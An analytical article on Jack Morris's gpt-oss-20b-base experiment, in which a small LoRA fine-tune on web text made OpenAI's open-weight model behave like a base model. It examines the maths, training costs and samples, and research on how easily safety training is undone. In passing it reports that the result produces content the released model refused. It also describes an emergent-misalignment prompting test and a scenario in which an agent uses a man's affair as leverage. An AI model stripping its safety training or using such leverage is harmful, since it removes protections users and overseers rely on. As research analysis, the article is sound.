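Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the base model gives the one the developer dislikes a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the other answer earns a reward that is higher by 5b, the odds of the disliked answer fall by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, to about 1 to 1,336. Its probability is then less than 0.1%, and a user might never see it.

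Someone who knows the rewards can undo this by dividing the 1,336 by the same factor of 148, which returns the odds to 1 to 9. An outsider with the released weights can calculate the odds of 1 to 1,336 exactly but doesn't know the factor. Guessing a reward gap of 3b gives base odds of about 1 to 67, while guessing 7b gives about 1 to 1.2. The base model might therefore have given the disliked answer 1.5% of the time or 45% of the time, and the released model would look the same in either case. The post-trained log-probability is the base log-probability plus r/b and a constant, so this is the equation W' = W + D again, with log-probabilities in place of weights. One could calculate r/b by comparing the two models, but that requires the base model.

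Even someone who knew the rewards might not recover the base model. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning first and use the resulting model, rather than the base model, as the reference for the KL penalty. Inverting the formula would then return the supervised model. The formula also describes the ideal result of training, while real training stops earlier and only approximates it.

The formula gives some reason for optimism about distribution recovery. Multiplying by an exponential never turns a positive probability into zero, so a suppressed answer keeps some probability. Two answers that earn the same reward also keep the relative odds they had in the base model. In this idealised picture, post-training alters only the choices that the reward distinguishes. An outsider might therefore get quite close to the base distribution by undoing a limited set of learned behaviours, without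 calculating the rewards. This possibility remains unconfirmed until someone measures how close the result is.

### Measuring the distance to a withheld model

Measuring the KL divergence between two models requires probabilities from both. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025), researchers used each fine-tuned model to generate 2,048 short stories about each of eight professions. They calculated every story's probability under the fine-tuned model and under the base, then used the ratio to estimate the divergence in both directions. With gpt-oss, an outsider can calculate probabilities under the released model but not under the withheld base, which is why Morris writes "with some error" without giving a figure.

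People who lack the base model have to judge a recovery by indirect evidence. They can read samples to see whether they look like ordinary documents, and they can measure the model's perplexity on web pages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A fine-tune that continues documents well will usually have lower perplexity on web pages than the assistant it came from.

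Neither check measures how close the result is to the base model the developer withheld. If the speculation about gpt-oss's synthetic training data is right, the real base model might be poor at imitating web pages. Fine-tuning the released model on web text could then produce a model that resembles a typical base model more than OpenAI's does. Its perplexity would improve while it became less like OpenAI's base model.

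OpenAI could settle the question without releasing any weights. It would need to run its own base model and the outsider's version on the same texts and publish the average divergence.

### A test on models with public base models

Outsiders can also test the recovery method on a family of models whose developer published both the base and the post-trained version. They would apply the fine-tuning recipe to the post-trained model without using the base model, then compare the result with the base model.

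The main measurement would be the KL divergence per token from the true base, on texts not used in the fine-tuning. It is meaningful only when compared with the same figure for the finished model before the recipe is applied. If the finished model starts at 0.40 and the fine-tuned version ends at 0.10, the recipe has closed three quarters of the gap. The texts should include questions and chats as well as ordinary documents, because an assistant and a base model differ most on questions and chats.

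A recovered model should have the same perplexity as the base model. Lower perplexity normally indicates a better model, but here it would also mean the recovery was inexact. The two models' answers to factual questions are also worth comparing, and the wrong answers may be the most informative. Two models can get the same score while making entirely different mistakes, so repeating the base model's errors is stronger evidence of recovery than matching its score.

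The test also needs a control in which the true base model gets the same fine-tuning, because training on a particular set of web pages changes any model, including one that was never an assistant. If the control has a divergence of 0.08, most of the remaining 0.10 in the example could come from the choice of web pages rather than from leftover post-training.

This could be tried on many models. Laubrock compared base and finished versions from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus families. The developers of the OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus models in that study also released checkpoints from between the stages of post-training, so a researcher could apply the recipe after each stage and see which stages it can undo. Olmo 3 7B is especially useful because its reasoning, conversational and RL-Zero versions all start from the same base. The reasoning version is probably the closest match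 for gpt-oss.

Some model families would make the test too easy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* quotes the Qwen2 technical report as saying that Alibaba put instruction data into pretraining. The commenter adds that the Qwen2 base models follow chat formats reliably and get benchmark scores comparable to those of the finished versions. When a base model already behaves like an assistant, the recipe has less to undo, so a good result is weak evidence that the recipe would work on a model with heavier post-training.

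No one seems to have published the full test. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to compare extraction on models such as Qwen's instruction-following ones, which would suit the test, but no results appear to have followed. Horwitz and colleagues checked their reconstructions against a known base, but only for LoRA fine-tunes. Ji and colleagues report that further fine-tuning tends to move post-trained models back towards their pretraining distribution. This makes recovery more plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the error would be for any particular recipe.

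A good result on Olmo 3 would give a range of measured errors from comparable models, where now we know only that there is some error. It would not prove that the same recipe works on gpt-oss, since OpenAI's post-training may have changed the model more, or in different ways.

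## The gpt-oss-20b-base experiment

Morris first tried prompting gpt-oss-20b to produce base-like text, but VentureBeat reports that this didn't work. After talking to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, he treated the problem as a small optimisation instead. If most of what the model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, a small low-rank update might be enough to make it continue text again, and ordinary training can find that update.

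Because the update is a small adapter trained on little text, it had little chance to add new facts, so whatever the new model gets right presumably comes from OpenAI's own training.

### The training run

Morris trained LoRA matrices to predict the next token in text from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, without using the chat format. According to VentureBeat, he kept the format as close as possible to that of pretraining so that the model would learn nothing new and only go back to writing freely.

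On the model page, jxm gives the settings as 1,500 steps with 16 texts per step, each at most 8,192 tokens long, and a learning rate of 0.000002. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. This one is very low for LoRA. Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall, in *Fine-tuning a Multilingual Reasoner with Hugging Face*, a tutorial on OpenAI's developer site, use a rate 100 times higher to teach the same model to reason in other languages. The two runs have a good deal in common otherwise:

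| | Morris | Beeching and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | About 20,000 web pages | 1,000 examples of reasoning in several languages |
| Longest text | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Texts per step | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |
| Stated rank | 16 | 8 |
| Stated layers for the MLP updates | 7, 15 and 23 | 7, 15 and 23 |
| Attention matrices | Not mentioned | All |
| Hardware | Eight H200 GPUs | One H100 GPU |
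| Time | Four days | About 18 minutes |

The MLP part of a layer contains the 32 sub-networks, called experts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. Layer numbers start at zero, so layers 7, 15 and 23 are the eighth, sixteenth and last of the model's 24.

Morris told VentureBeat that Hugging Face's training software crashed frequently and supported only certain ways of training mixture-of-experts models. He wrote his own program around it that saved checkpoints often and skipped any batch of text that might overload the GPUs' memory.

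After training, he merged the adapter into the original weights, so users download a complete model instead of a small add-on. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 42 gigabytes, roughly three times the size of OpenAI's compressed release. He published it under the permissive MIT licence, with a warning that it was a research prototype.

### What it cost

At 1,500 steps, 16 texts per step and up to 8,192 tokens per text, the model was trained on at most 196,608,000 tokens. The true number is probably much lower, because many web pages are far shorter than 8,192 tokens and the batches that Morris skipped to save memory were presumably among the longest. VentureBeat's figure of around 20,000 documents is also below the 24,000 that the settings imply.

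OpenAI says only that its pretraining data contained "trillions of tokens". If that means at least two trillion, Morris used less than one ten-thousandth as much text.

Morris's run used eight GPUs for four days, or 768 GPU-hours. OpenAI reports 2.1 million H100-hours for training gpt-oss-120b and "almost 10x fewer" for gpt-oss-20b, so the smaller model took a little over 210,000. Morris used less than 0.4% of that. The comparison is slightly rough because he used H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

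Morris hasn't said what he paid to rent the GPUs. The run took 768 GPU-hours, so it would have cost about $2,300 at an assumed $3 an hour, or about $3,800 at $5. At $3 an hour, OpenAI's training run for the smaller model would have cost more than $630,000. The 768 GPU-hours exclude crashed runs and failed experiments, and the estimates don't count Morris's own time, so the whole project cost more. Still, a graduate student or a hobbyist with some savings could afford to repeat the final run.

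The experiment could probably be much cheaper. Morris used at least 37 times as many GPU-hours per token as OpenAI did, even though LoRA needs less computing per token than full training. At the speed Beeching and colleagues report, 24,000 examples would take 7.2 hours on one GPU. Even if Morris's web pages were ten times as long as their examples, the total would be roughly 72 hours, or $216 at the assumed rate. His difficulties with the software may well account for most of the difference.

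### The size of the adapter

The model page gives two incompatible accounts of how much of the model Morris changed. Morris writes that he fine-tuned only the MLP layers at positions 7, 15 and 23, at rank 16, "to ensure the lowest rank possible", but the page also gives the number of trainable parameters as 60,162,048, or 0.3% of the model.

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, LoRA at rank r trains r × (m + n) numbers. Each expert in gpt-oss-20b has three matrices that appear to measure 2,880 by 2,880, but the software joins two of them into one matrix of 5,760 by 2,880. For each unit of rank, an expert therefore needs

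(5,760 + 2,880) + (2,880 + 2,880) = 14,400 parameters

With 32 experts in each of three layers, that makes 1,382,400 parameters per unit of rank. At rank 16 the total is 22,118,400, just over a third of the published number. Treating the joined matrices as separate raises the total to 26,542,080, which doesn't match either.

The published number does match if the adapter also covers the attention matrices. OpenAI's model card gives each layer 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all with 64 dimensions. Two of a layer's attention matrices therefore connect 2,880 numbers with 4,096, and the other two connect 2,880 with 512. For each unit of rank, they need

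2 × (2,880 + 4,096) + 2 × (2,880 + 512) = 20,736 parameters

Over 24 layers, this makes 497,664. The possible totals are:

| Matrices in the adapter | Per unit of rank | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in three layers | 1,382,400 | 22,118,400 | 44,236,800 |
| Attention in all 24 layers | 497,664 | 7,962,624 | 15,925,248 |
| Both | 1,880,064 | 30,081,024 | 60,162,048 |

Rank 32 on both sets of matrices gives exactly the published number. Beeching and colleagues train the same matrices at rank 8. The match doesn't show which statement is wrong, because the number and the description could come from different runs.

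The page's total for the "original model", 20,974,919,232 parameters, has a smaller error because it seems to include the adapter. Subtracting the adapter leaves 20,914,757,184, which rounds to OpenAI's figure of 20.91 billion.

The discrepancy affects what people can conclude from the experiment. If Morris changed only the experts in three layers, then that was enough to stop the model from treating every prompt as a request, and the other 21 layers kept the weights OpenAI released. If he also trained the attention matrices, the update reached every layer. The experiment would still support the claim that a very small change is enough, since 60 million parameters is a tiny fraction of the model, but there would be much less reason to think that changing three layers is enough.

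Anyone could check this by subtracting OpenAI's published weights from Morris's. A clear difference in the attention matrices outside the three layers would mean the page's description is incomplete. No difference would be weaker evidence, because saving the merged weights in 16 bits can round away very small changes.

### What the model writes

Morris published eight samples from what he calls "some random prompts", in addition to the quiz questions the model wrote after "What is the capital of France?". Most of the eight read like text from the web. The model continues a greeting as a comment under an article about Florida's cannabis industry. It follows a question about its favourite coding language with "Let me know in the comments" and then an advertisement for web design. After "Hi! what's your name?", it writes as a 19-year-old called Tiffani who loves to sing, then writes the other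 person's side of the conversation too. The prompt "google.com/" produces a long advertising link full of tracking codes.

The model's output is uneven. One sample describes Carmen Sandiego as the player's partner in a computer game, though she is the thief players chase, and later calls her "Caban Sandiego". An article on why the sky is blue has stray spaces in the middle of words, like text copied from a badly scanned document. When Morris gave the model the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", it got the next two lines right, ended the fourth with "outgimbling" instead of "outgrabe", and then made up more of the poem. Such errors are not unusual for a base model, because it also imitates the mistakes that fill much of the web.

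The samples are good evidence that the model no longer answers every prompt as an assistant, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's base model, because Morris had just trained the model on web pages and would expect its output to resemble them. The "Jabberwocky" sample is a little more informative, since the model more likely learned those lines during OpenAI's training than from the 20,000 pages. The released model's continuations of the same prompts, without the chat format, would have helped readers judge how much the fine-tuning had changed.

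VentureBeat reports that the new model will also produce content that the released one refuses, including lists of profanity and instructions for building a weapon or planning illegal activities. There are no figures on how often it does so or whether the instructions would work. The loss of refusals is poor evidence that a model has returned to its base state, because OpenAI removed refusals from gpt-oss-120b in its own safety tests without trying to make it write like a base model.

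The model reproduced three of six book excerpts, but the tests were short, and Morris doesn't appear to have reported how gpt-oss-20b itself did on the same excerpts. So it is unclear whether his fine-tuning made the passages easier to get or whether a user could already have gotten them from gpt-oss-20b with the right prompt.

Morris found that gpt-oss-20b-base sometimes replies like a polite chatbot when a prompt has the layout "Human: … Assistant: …". This behavior could be left over from OpenAI's post-training, but it isn't conclusive evidence of that, because an ordinary base model trained on chat transcripts from the web may also continue such a prompt with a polite answer.

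The model's behaviour with OpenAI's chat template is harder to explain in that way. The template's special tokens mark turns and separate the model's reasoning from its final answer. With this template, Morris's version can still work through reasoning tasks, though jxm expects its performance to be "somewhat degraded across the board". A base model that had never seen these tokens would not be expected to start reasoning in response to them. The original base model would almost certainly behave differently, unless OpenAI included examples in this format in its pretraining data.

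Users therefore have to choose the mode by how they format the prompt. Morris tells them that to get base-like text, they should leave out the template and put a single start-of-text token before the prompt. With the template, they get something close to the reasoning model they already had.

### Is it only a fine-tune?

Morris's announcement drew some criticism for its terminology. In a thread titled "GPT-OSS-20B extracted to a base model without alignment" on frontpage, a site that displays Hacker News discussions, a user called NitpickLawyer objected that the model was not a base model and that Morris hadn't extracted anything. The user said he had made a fine-tune and "used all the wrong names for it".

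A user called fallpeak, who thought the work "really neat", made a more useful objection. According to fallpeak, post-training teaches a model how an assistant character behaves and also makes it expect every prompt to be part of a conversation with that character, an effect that is unusually strong in gpt-oss. Fallpeak thought Morris had removed this expectation but left the character in place, so a prompt that resembles a chat would still tend to bring out the old responses.

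Morris's observations fit this account well. The model continues ordinary text as a base model would, sometimes responds like a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a chat, and can still reason when given the full template.

Morris replied to critics that he had recovered the distribution "with some error", not the weights. This answers the complaint that a fine-tune cannot return the original weights, but not fallpeak's objection, which is also about the distribution. If fallpeak is right, the error is probably small on news articles and much larger on anything that resembles a chat. Morris hasn't reported an average error, and a single average could hide that difference.

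His wording made the result sound stronger than it was. On the model page, he accurately describes an "adapted version" of gpt-oss-20b that he fine-tuned "to function as a base model", but in the next paragraph he says it "is a base model". In his posts he wrote that "we basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training", although the model can still reason and follow the chat template, which is much of what that training taught it.

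Still, the term "fine-tune" alone doesn't fully describe the experiment. Most fine-tunes add a skill or a style, while this one mainly makes the model use abilities it already had but seldom showed, a difference that NitpickLawyer's objection overlooks. Morris used fewer than 200 million tokens of web text and a very low learning rate. That could not have taught a model English, coding and world knowledge from nothing, so nearly everything the model draws on must already have been in OpenAI's weights.

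Without more measurements, it is impossible to say how well the method worked. An outsider cannot compare the model directly with OpenAI's base, but Morris could have run other tests. He published no perplexity on web pages outside the training set, which would at least have shown how much better his version predicts ordinary text than the released model does. He also published no benchmark scores. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scores 85.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, when it reasons at length. A score for Morris's version would have shown how much it can still answer without that reasoning.

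The experiment also had no control to separate what the model recovered from what it learned from FineWeb. One option would be to repeat the run with a different kind of text, such as novels or computer code, and give both versions the same neutral prompts. If their output probabilities were nearly the same, the base-like behaviour would probably have come from OpenAI's weights. If one version tended to write fiction and the other blog comments, the training text would be strongly affecting the output, and it would be misleading to call either result the base model's distribution.

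### Later uses, and the larger model

At least one person has used Morris's model in a safety experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent misalignment prompting jxm/gpt-oss-20b-base*, an anonymous note, describes an attempt to get the same effect from a prompt alone. The experimenter first asked what to do about an unsatisfactory husband and got a list of mostly sensible suggestions, such as seeing a counsellor or talking to a friend. When the experimenter put a sentence about loving to write insecure code and two examples of such code before the same question, the list began with divorce, moved on to killing, and broke down into repetition.

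The result is interesting but very weak. The note shows one answer to one question for each condition, and its code samples tokens at random, so another run could have turned out differently. Without a comparison with secure code, we can't tell whether the insecurity mattered or whether any long passage of code would have confused the model. The repetitive answer looks more like a malfunction than a change of character. The note's code also omits the start-of-text token that Morris recommends. Even a careful version of the experiment couldn't show whether the harmful answers came from pretraining or from remnants of OpenAI's post-training. Using a true base model would rule out the second explanation.

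People have also considered building a new assistant from the model. *GPT-oss is an extremely stupid model*, a forum post, discusses a test scenario in which an AI agent could use a man's affair as leverage against him. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini identified this leverage, but the released gpt-oss did not. One commenter bet that Morris's "re-based" model, after new instruction training, would do as well as Qwen models of similar size. That result would suggest that OpenAI's post-training, rather than its pretraining, caused the failure. The bet is only a guess, but it would be fairly cheap to test.

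Nobody seems to have published a similar version of gpt-oss-120b. Computing cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the larger model uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one. If the cost grows in proportion, Morris's recipe would take about 1,090 GPU-hours, or around $3,300 at the assumed $3 an hour. Memory is a bigger problem, because at 16 bits per weight, the larger model's weights alone take up about 234 gigabytes. That is more than a single H200 holds, but well within the capacity of the eight Morris used.

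## Why a small update can restore base-like behaviour, and where it falls short

Morris trained about 60 million parameters at most, on fewer than 200 million tokens, and gpt-oss-20b stopped treating every prompt as a request. The argument for why so little was enough has three premises:

1. Post-training changes little of what the model stored during pretraining.
2. The change is simple enough for a small update to offset.
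3. Ordinary web text pushes the model in the right direction.

Each premise can be true of one behaviour and false of another.

### What post-training leaves in place

Laubrock's comparison of six base models with their post-trained versions provides some of the best evidence that the results of pretraining survive post-training. He asked the models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts and whether simple statements were true. He also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal activations instead of its output.

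The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers somewhat worse on average. With negated statements, probes could identify the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training improved their answers. In both cases, the base model already contained the information, and post-training mainly changed how the model used it to answer. However, in one of the four models where Laubrock traced the improvement, changes in how the model represented the statement itself also contributed strongly.

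Some internal mechanisms also predate post-training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four instruction-tuned models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the judgement, while other units, which the researchers call counterweights, pushed against it. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, the counterweights' opposition shrank roughly in proportion. They also report the same response in the base checkpoints.

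Earlier studies that Laubrock reviews mostly agree. One found that a model's internal representation of whether it is being evaluated already exists in the base model, though supervised fine-tuning strengthens it. Another found that much of what chat training adds is located at the special tokens that mark turns. But post-training must also have changed how gpt-oss responds to ordinary text, because Morris couldn't get base-like text from it by prompting alone. If the changes were only at those tokens, leaving out the chat template would have been enough.

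Finding a mechanism in a post-trained model doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training produced it. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identified attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that pick up a user's stated opinion and bias the model towards agreeing with it. Switching off a few of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B removed most of the false agreement and barely affected accuracy. The experiments used only instruction-tuned models, so the heads could have come from either stage.

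Nobody ran these tests on gpt-oss, and all of them concern particular judgements. The results make it plausible that post-training leaves most of a model's knowledge intact, but can't rule out that it overwrites some facts.

### How little information a reward supplies

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, makes the best-known argument that reinforcement learning makes a simple change to a model. Its lead author was John Schulman, whose conversation with Morris had helped prompt the gpt-oss experiment a month earlier.

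In the usual kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning, each attempt at a problem, called an episode, gets one score. For each episode, the training program calculates two things:

- the direction in which to move the weights to make that attempt more probable, and
- a number for how much better or worse than average the attempt scored.

The training algorithm multiplies a direction by a score to get the update. The direction depends only on the model and the attempt, so all the information about what the developer wants comes from the score. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit per attempt, while a score with eight levels could supply up to three bits.

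In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the scores supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for that model, at rank 1, has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. In practice, rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning.

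The same calculation works for a full-scale reasoning model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5,324,800 episodes, or about 5.3 million bits (two thirds of a megabyte) at one bit per episode. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 60 million parameters could hold about 120 million bits, roughly 23 times as much.

Thinking Machines Lab limits the claim to this family of algorithms, since other algorithms could learn more from each episode. One bit is also an upper limit, and a model that fails every attempt learns nothing because no attempt scores better than average.

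*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also made gpt-oss-20b-base, took the idea much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes random patterns of change to the model's matrices and trains only the numbers that set the strength of each pattern. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on the GSM8K word problems.

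The size of that gain is unclear because the text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, while the results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. If the table is right, the gain on GSM8K was only about 3 points. Harder tests provide more convincing evidence. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning, so the small update achieved about two thirds of the full improvement. The starting model had already had instruction training, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that a small update can bring out an existing ability than that it can create a new one.

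It also doesn't transfer directly to the gpt-oss experiment, which trained on next-token prediction. With that method, training 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K, and the researchers estimate that matching reinforcement learning would take updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Example texts contain much besides what the model needs to learn, and the model gets no score for distinguishing the relevant parts from the rest.

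### Few bits can still move many weights

The information argument doesn't help with weight recovery. It puts no limit on how far the weights move. In TinyLoRA, changing a single number can alter every entry of every matrix that shares it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward only scales an update direction that covers all the weights, and that direction depends on the thousands of random token choices in each attempt. An outsider who learned every reward would still need the attempts to retrace the weight changes.

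A change that took few bits to make may also take many bits to undo. A one-line command can delete a library of books from a computer, but restoring them requires another copy of the books. A small update can offset post-training only if post-training redirected the model's knowledge without erasing it, so the second premise depends on the first.

There is good evidence that many fine-tuning changes are reversible. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained LoRA adapters for 26 tasks and behaviours on 18 models, then compared each model's internal activations before and after. Most of the change was the same for every input. Keeping only this constant part preserved 85% of the improvement on the tasks.

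Training only one constant vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations whatever the input, gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA at rank 8 and 62.0% for the original models. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this took about 40,000 parameters, while LoRA used 9.2 million. Such a change is as easy to undo as to make, because one can subtract the same vectors.

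Gröger and colleagues also trained updates with no limit on rank. The weight changes became much more complicated, but 95% of what they added to the activations, measured by squared length, was still the same for every input. This helps explain how a base model's behaviour could be easy to restore when its weights are not.

However, each of these adapters was trained on one narrow task, and 14 of the 18 models had already been through instruction and preference training. Full post-training covers reasoning, tool use, refusals and conversational style, each of which may need its own shift. The constant part also retained less of the improvement (74%) when the task was an arbitrary cipher or lookup table that the model could not have learned earlier. A simple shift therefore accounts for less of the effect of post-training as the amount of new material increases.

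### Do models spring back?

Even if a small update could offset post-training, the training data still has to produce that update. Ji and colleagues describe a property called elasticity, which is a reason to expect that almost any further training will help. A model is elastic if a simple procedure is enough to return it to its earlier behaviour, a process they call inverse alignment.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the model to two springs joined end to end, one for the pretraining data and one for the post-training data. The larger a dataset is, the stiffer its spring, and the same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one. According to the paper's theorem, a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there was 1,000 times as much pretraining data as post-training data, the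 model's fit to the post-training data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

The theorem treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, which tends to favour the last dataset. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation.

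Their experiments are more direct. In one, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saved three checkpoints along the way and collected responses from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap varied from 0.0002 to 0.096. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses, the loss was 0.159 when the second checkpoint was trained on the first's responses and 0.202 when the first was trained on the second's.

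This evidence is weaker than the perfect record suggests. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints' responses were easier to predict, and none of the comparisons included the base model.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The models trained on the most positive or safe examples scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest before the decline levelled off. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. But training on negative reviews pushes a model towards negativity, so a falling score doesn't show that the model is becoming more like its base. The researchers could not test full-scale pretraining and post-training because of the cost.

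Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the effect works in both directions. Models trained to behave safely quickly lost that behaviour after further training on unsafe examples. A little harmless data was enough to make models trained to misbehave well-behaved again, just as readily. Both results fit elasticity, since the models moved back towards their starting point, but the paper explains them differently.

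In its simplest form, the force that pulls a model away from a trained behaviour is

−a × C₁ + (1 − a) × C₂

where a is the probability of the trained behaviour. C₁ measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are when it shows that behaviour, and C₂ does the same when it doesn't. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is 1 for a single certain token and 0.1 for ten equally likely ones. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its other responses vary, so that C₂ is 0.1. If it always refuses with the same word, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ways to begin a refusal, the force is only −0.08. No separate term represents the pretraining data. A narrow habit is unstable because it is narrow.

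To test this, the researchers gave models four kinds of safety training, ranging from a fixed template to responses in varied styles. Among equally safe models, those with narrower safety training lost that safety faster during later training, even on Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. This supports the third premise better than the original elasticity experiments do, because it shows that text can weaken a habit without opposing it. Refusals in stock phrases should therefore be among the first behaviours to weaken.

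Recovering a base model's output distribution can still leave effects of post-training in the model. Huang and colleagues trained a behaviour in, trained it out until the score matched the original baseline, then trained it in again. The longer the initial training had been, the faster the behaviour returned. Two models can therefore score the same on a test and still respond differently to further training. A base-like version of gpt-oss might relearn to be an assistant faster than OpenAI's real base model would learn it, and readers could not detect this difference from samples of its writing.

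### Distillation supplies far more than a reward

The one-bit estimate covers only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI also used large-scale distillation to make gpt-oss. A model trained to imitate text learns from every token. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token, as an upper limit on what a model would need to memorise it.

On that estimate, one reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens supplies as much information as 20,000 pass-or-fail scores, and 266 such traces would match the whole of R1-Zero's training. A million traces would come to 20 billion bits. At 2 bits per weight, that is about 166 times what an adapter of 60 million parameters could hold and almost half of what gpt-oss-20b could store. The million is an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't said how much text it used. The true requirement is lower because the model would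 learn general habits from the traces rather than memorise every word, but how much lower is an open question.

New material on this scale might displace old knowledge, especially in a small model. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage for each token of its training data. The same method gives about 0.3 bits per token for gpt-oss-20b if OpenAI pretrained it on two trillion tokens, and less if it used more. A model with so little storage has probably already discarded most of the detail in its training text. Training on 20,000 web pages could not restore any knowledge that distillation later displaced, unless the pages happened to contain it.

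It matters when OpenAI trained the model on the distilled text. If this happened during pretraining, the text also shaped the withheld base model, so there is no need to undo its effects. If it happened afterwards, the real base model lacks some of the reasoning habits that Morris's version still shows with the chat template. A small update can stop the model from using those habits on ordinary text without removing them, which is enough for base-like behaviour but not for a close match to the base model's probabilities.

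### Variety and calibration

People often want base models for the variety of their output. Reward training reduces that variety by scaling up the probability of preferred answers. Suppose a base model has ten equally likely ways to open a story, and post-training raises one to 91% and leaves the others at 1% each. The perplexity falls from 10 to about 1.6, and someone who asked for a hundred stories would get the same opening about 91 times.

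Training on web pages should make the output more varied again, because web pages open in many ways. But the model learns how often each opening occurs on those pages, not how often OpenAI's base model would have used it.

Calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Next-token training encourages this. If a token follows 70% of the time, a model that predicts 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 95% has 0.93. But training that rewards only correct answers can keep making a successful answer more probable after the model is overconfident. A short run on web text should therefore improve calibration on web text. It has much less effect on how confident the model is when it answers an exam question, because few web pages look like exam questions.

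Laubrock measured something close to calibration by telling models how common AI-written texts were and checking how much this changed their answers. If the stated odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, an ideal judge triples its own odds that a text is AI-written. The base models adjusted too little, and most of the post-trained models adjusted too much. Recovering the base model would therefore mean restoring its under-adjustment, so a fine-tune that made the model perfectly calibrated would not recover the base model's behaviour.

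The fine-tuning experiments by Ji and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues measured safety, misbehaviour and sentiment, so they don't show whether variety or calibration returns. Morris didn't measure variety or calibration either.

### The pull of the recovery text

Fine-tuning on web pages makes a model's output more like those pages. OpenAI's pretraining mixture, which emphasised science and coding, is not available for this fine-tuning. The model gets closer to the base where the web pages resemble that mixture, but may not where they differ.

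Suppose a base model is given the opening of a news article and continues it 95% of the time. The released model does so 60% of the time, and fine-tuning it on web pages brings this back to 95%. When given a question laid out as a chat, the base model replies helpfully 40% of the time and otherwise writes a joke, an insult or another question, as people do online. The released model replies helpfully 95% of the time, and fine-tuning lowers this only to 90% because the data contains few chats.

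| Context | KL divergence from base, before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 0.33 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Chat | 1.14 | 0.75 | 34% |
| Test set with 99% articles and 1% chats | 0.34 | 0.01 | 98% |

A tester who reported only the average would claim an almost perfect recovery, even though the model still behaves much like the assistant in any conversation.

More training wouldn't necessarily fix this. If the few chats in the web data come from customer-service pages where 80% of replies are helpful, the model's rate of helpful replies will settle near 80%, not 40%. Its prose will also drift towards the style of the web data and away from that of OpenAI's pretraining mixture. A short run at a low learning rate, like Morris's, limits that drift but preserves more of the assistant's behaviour.

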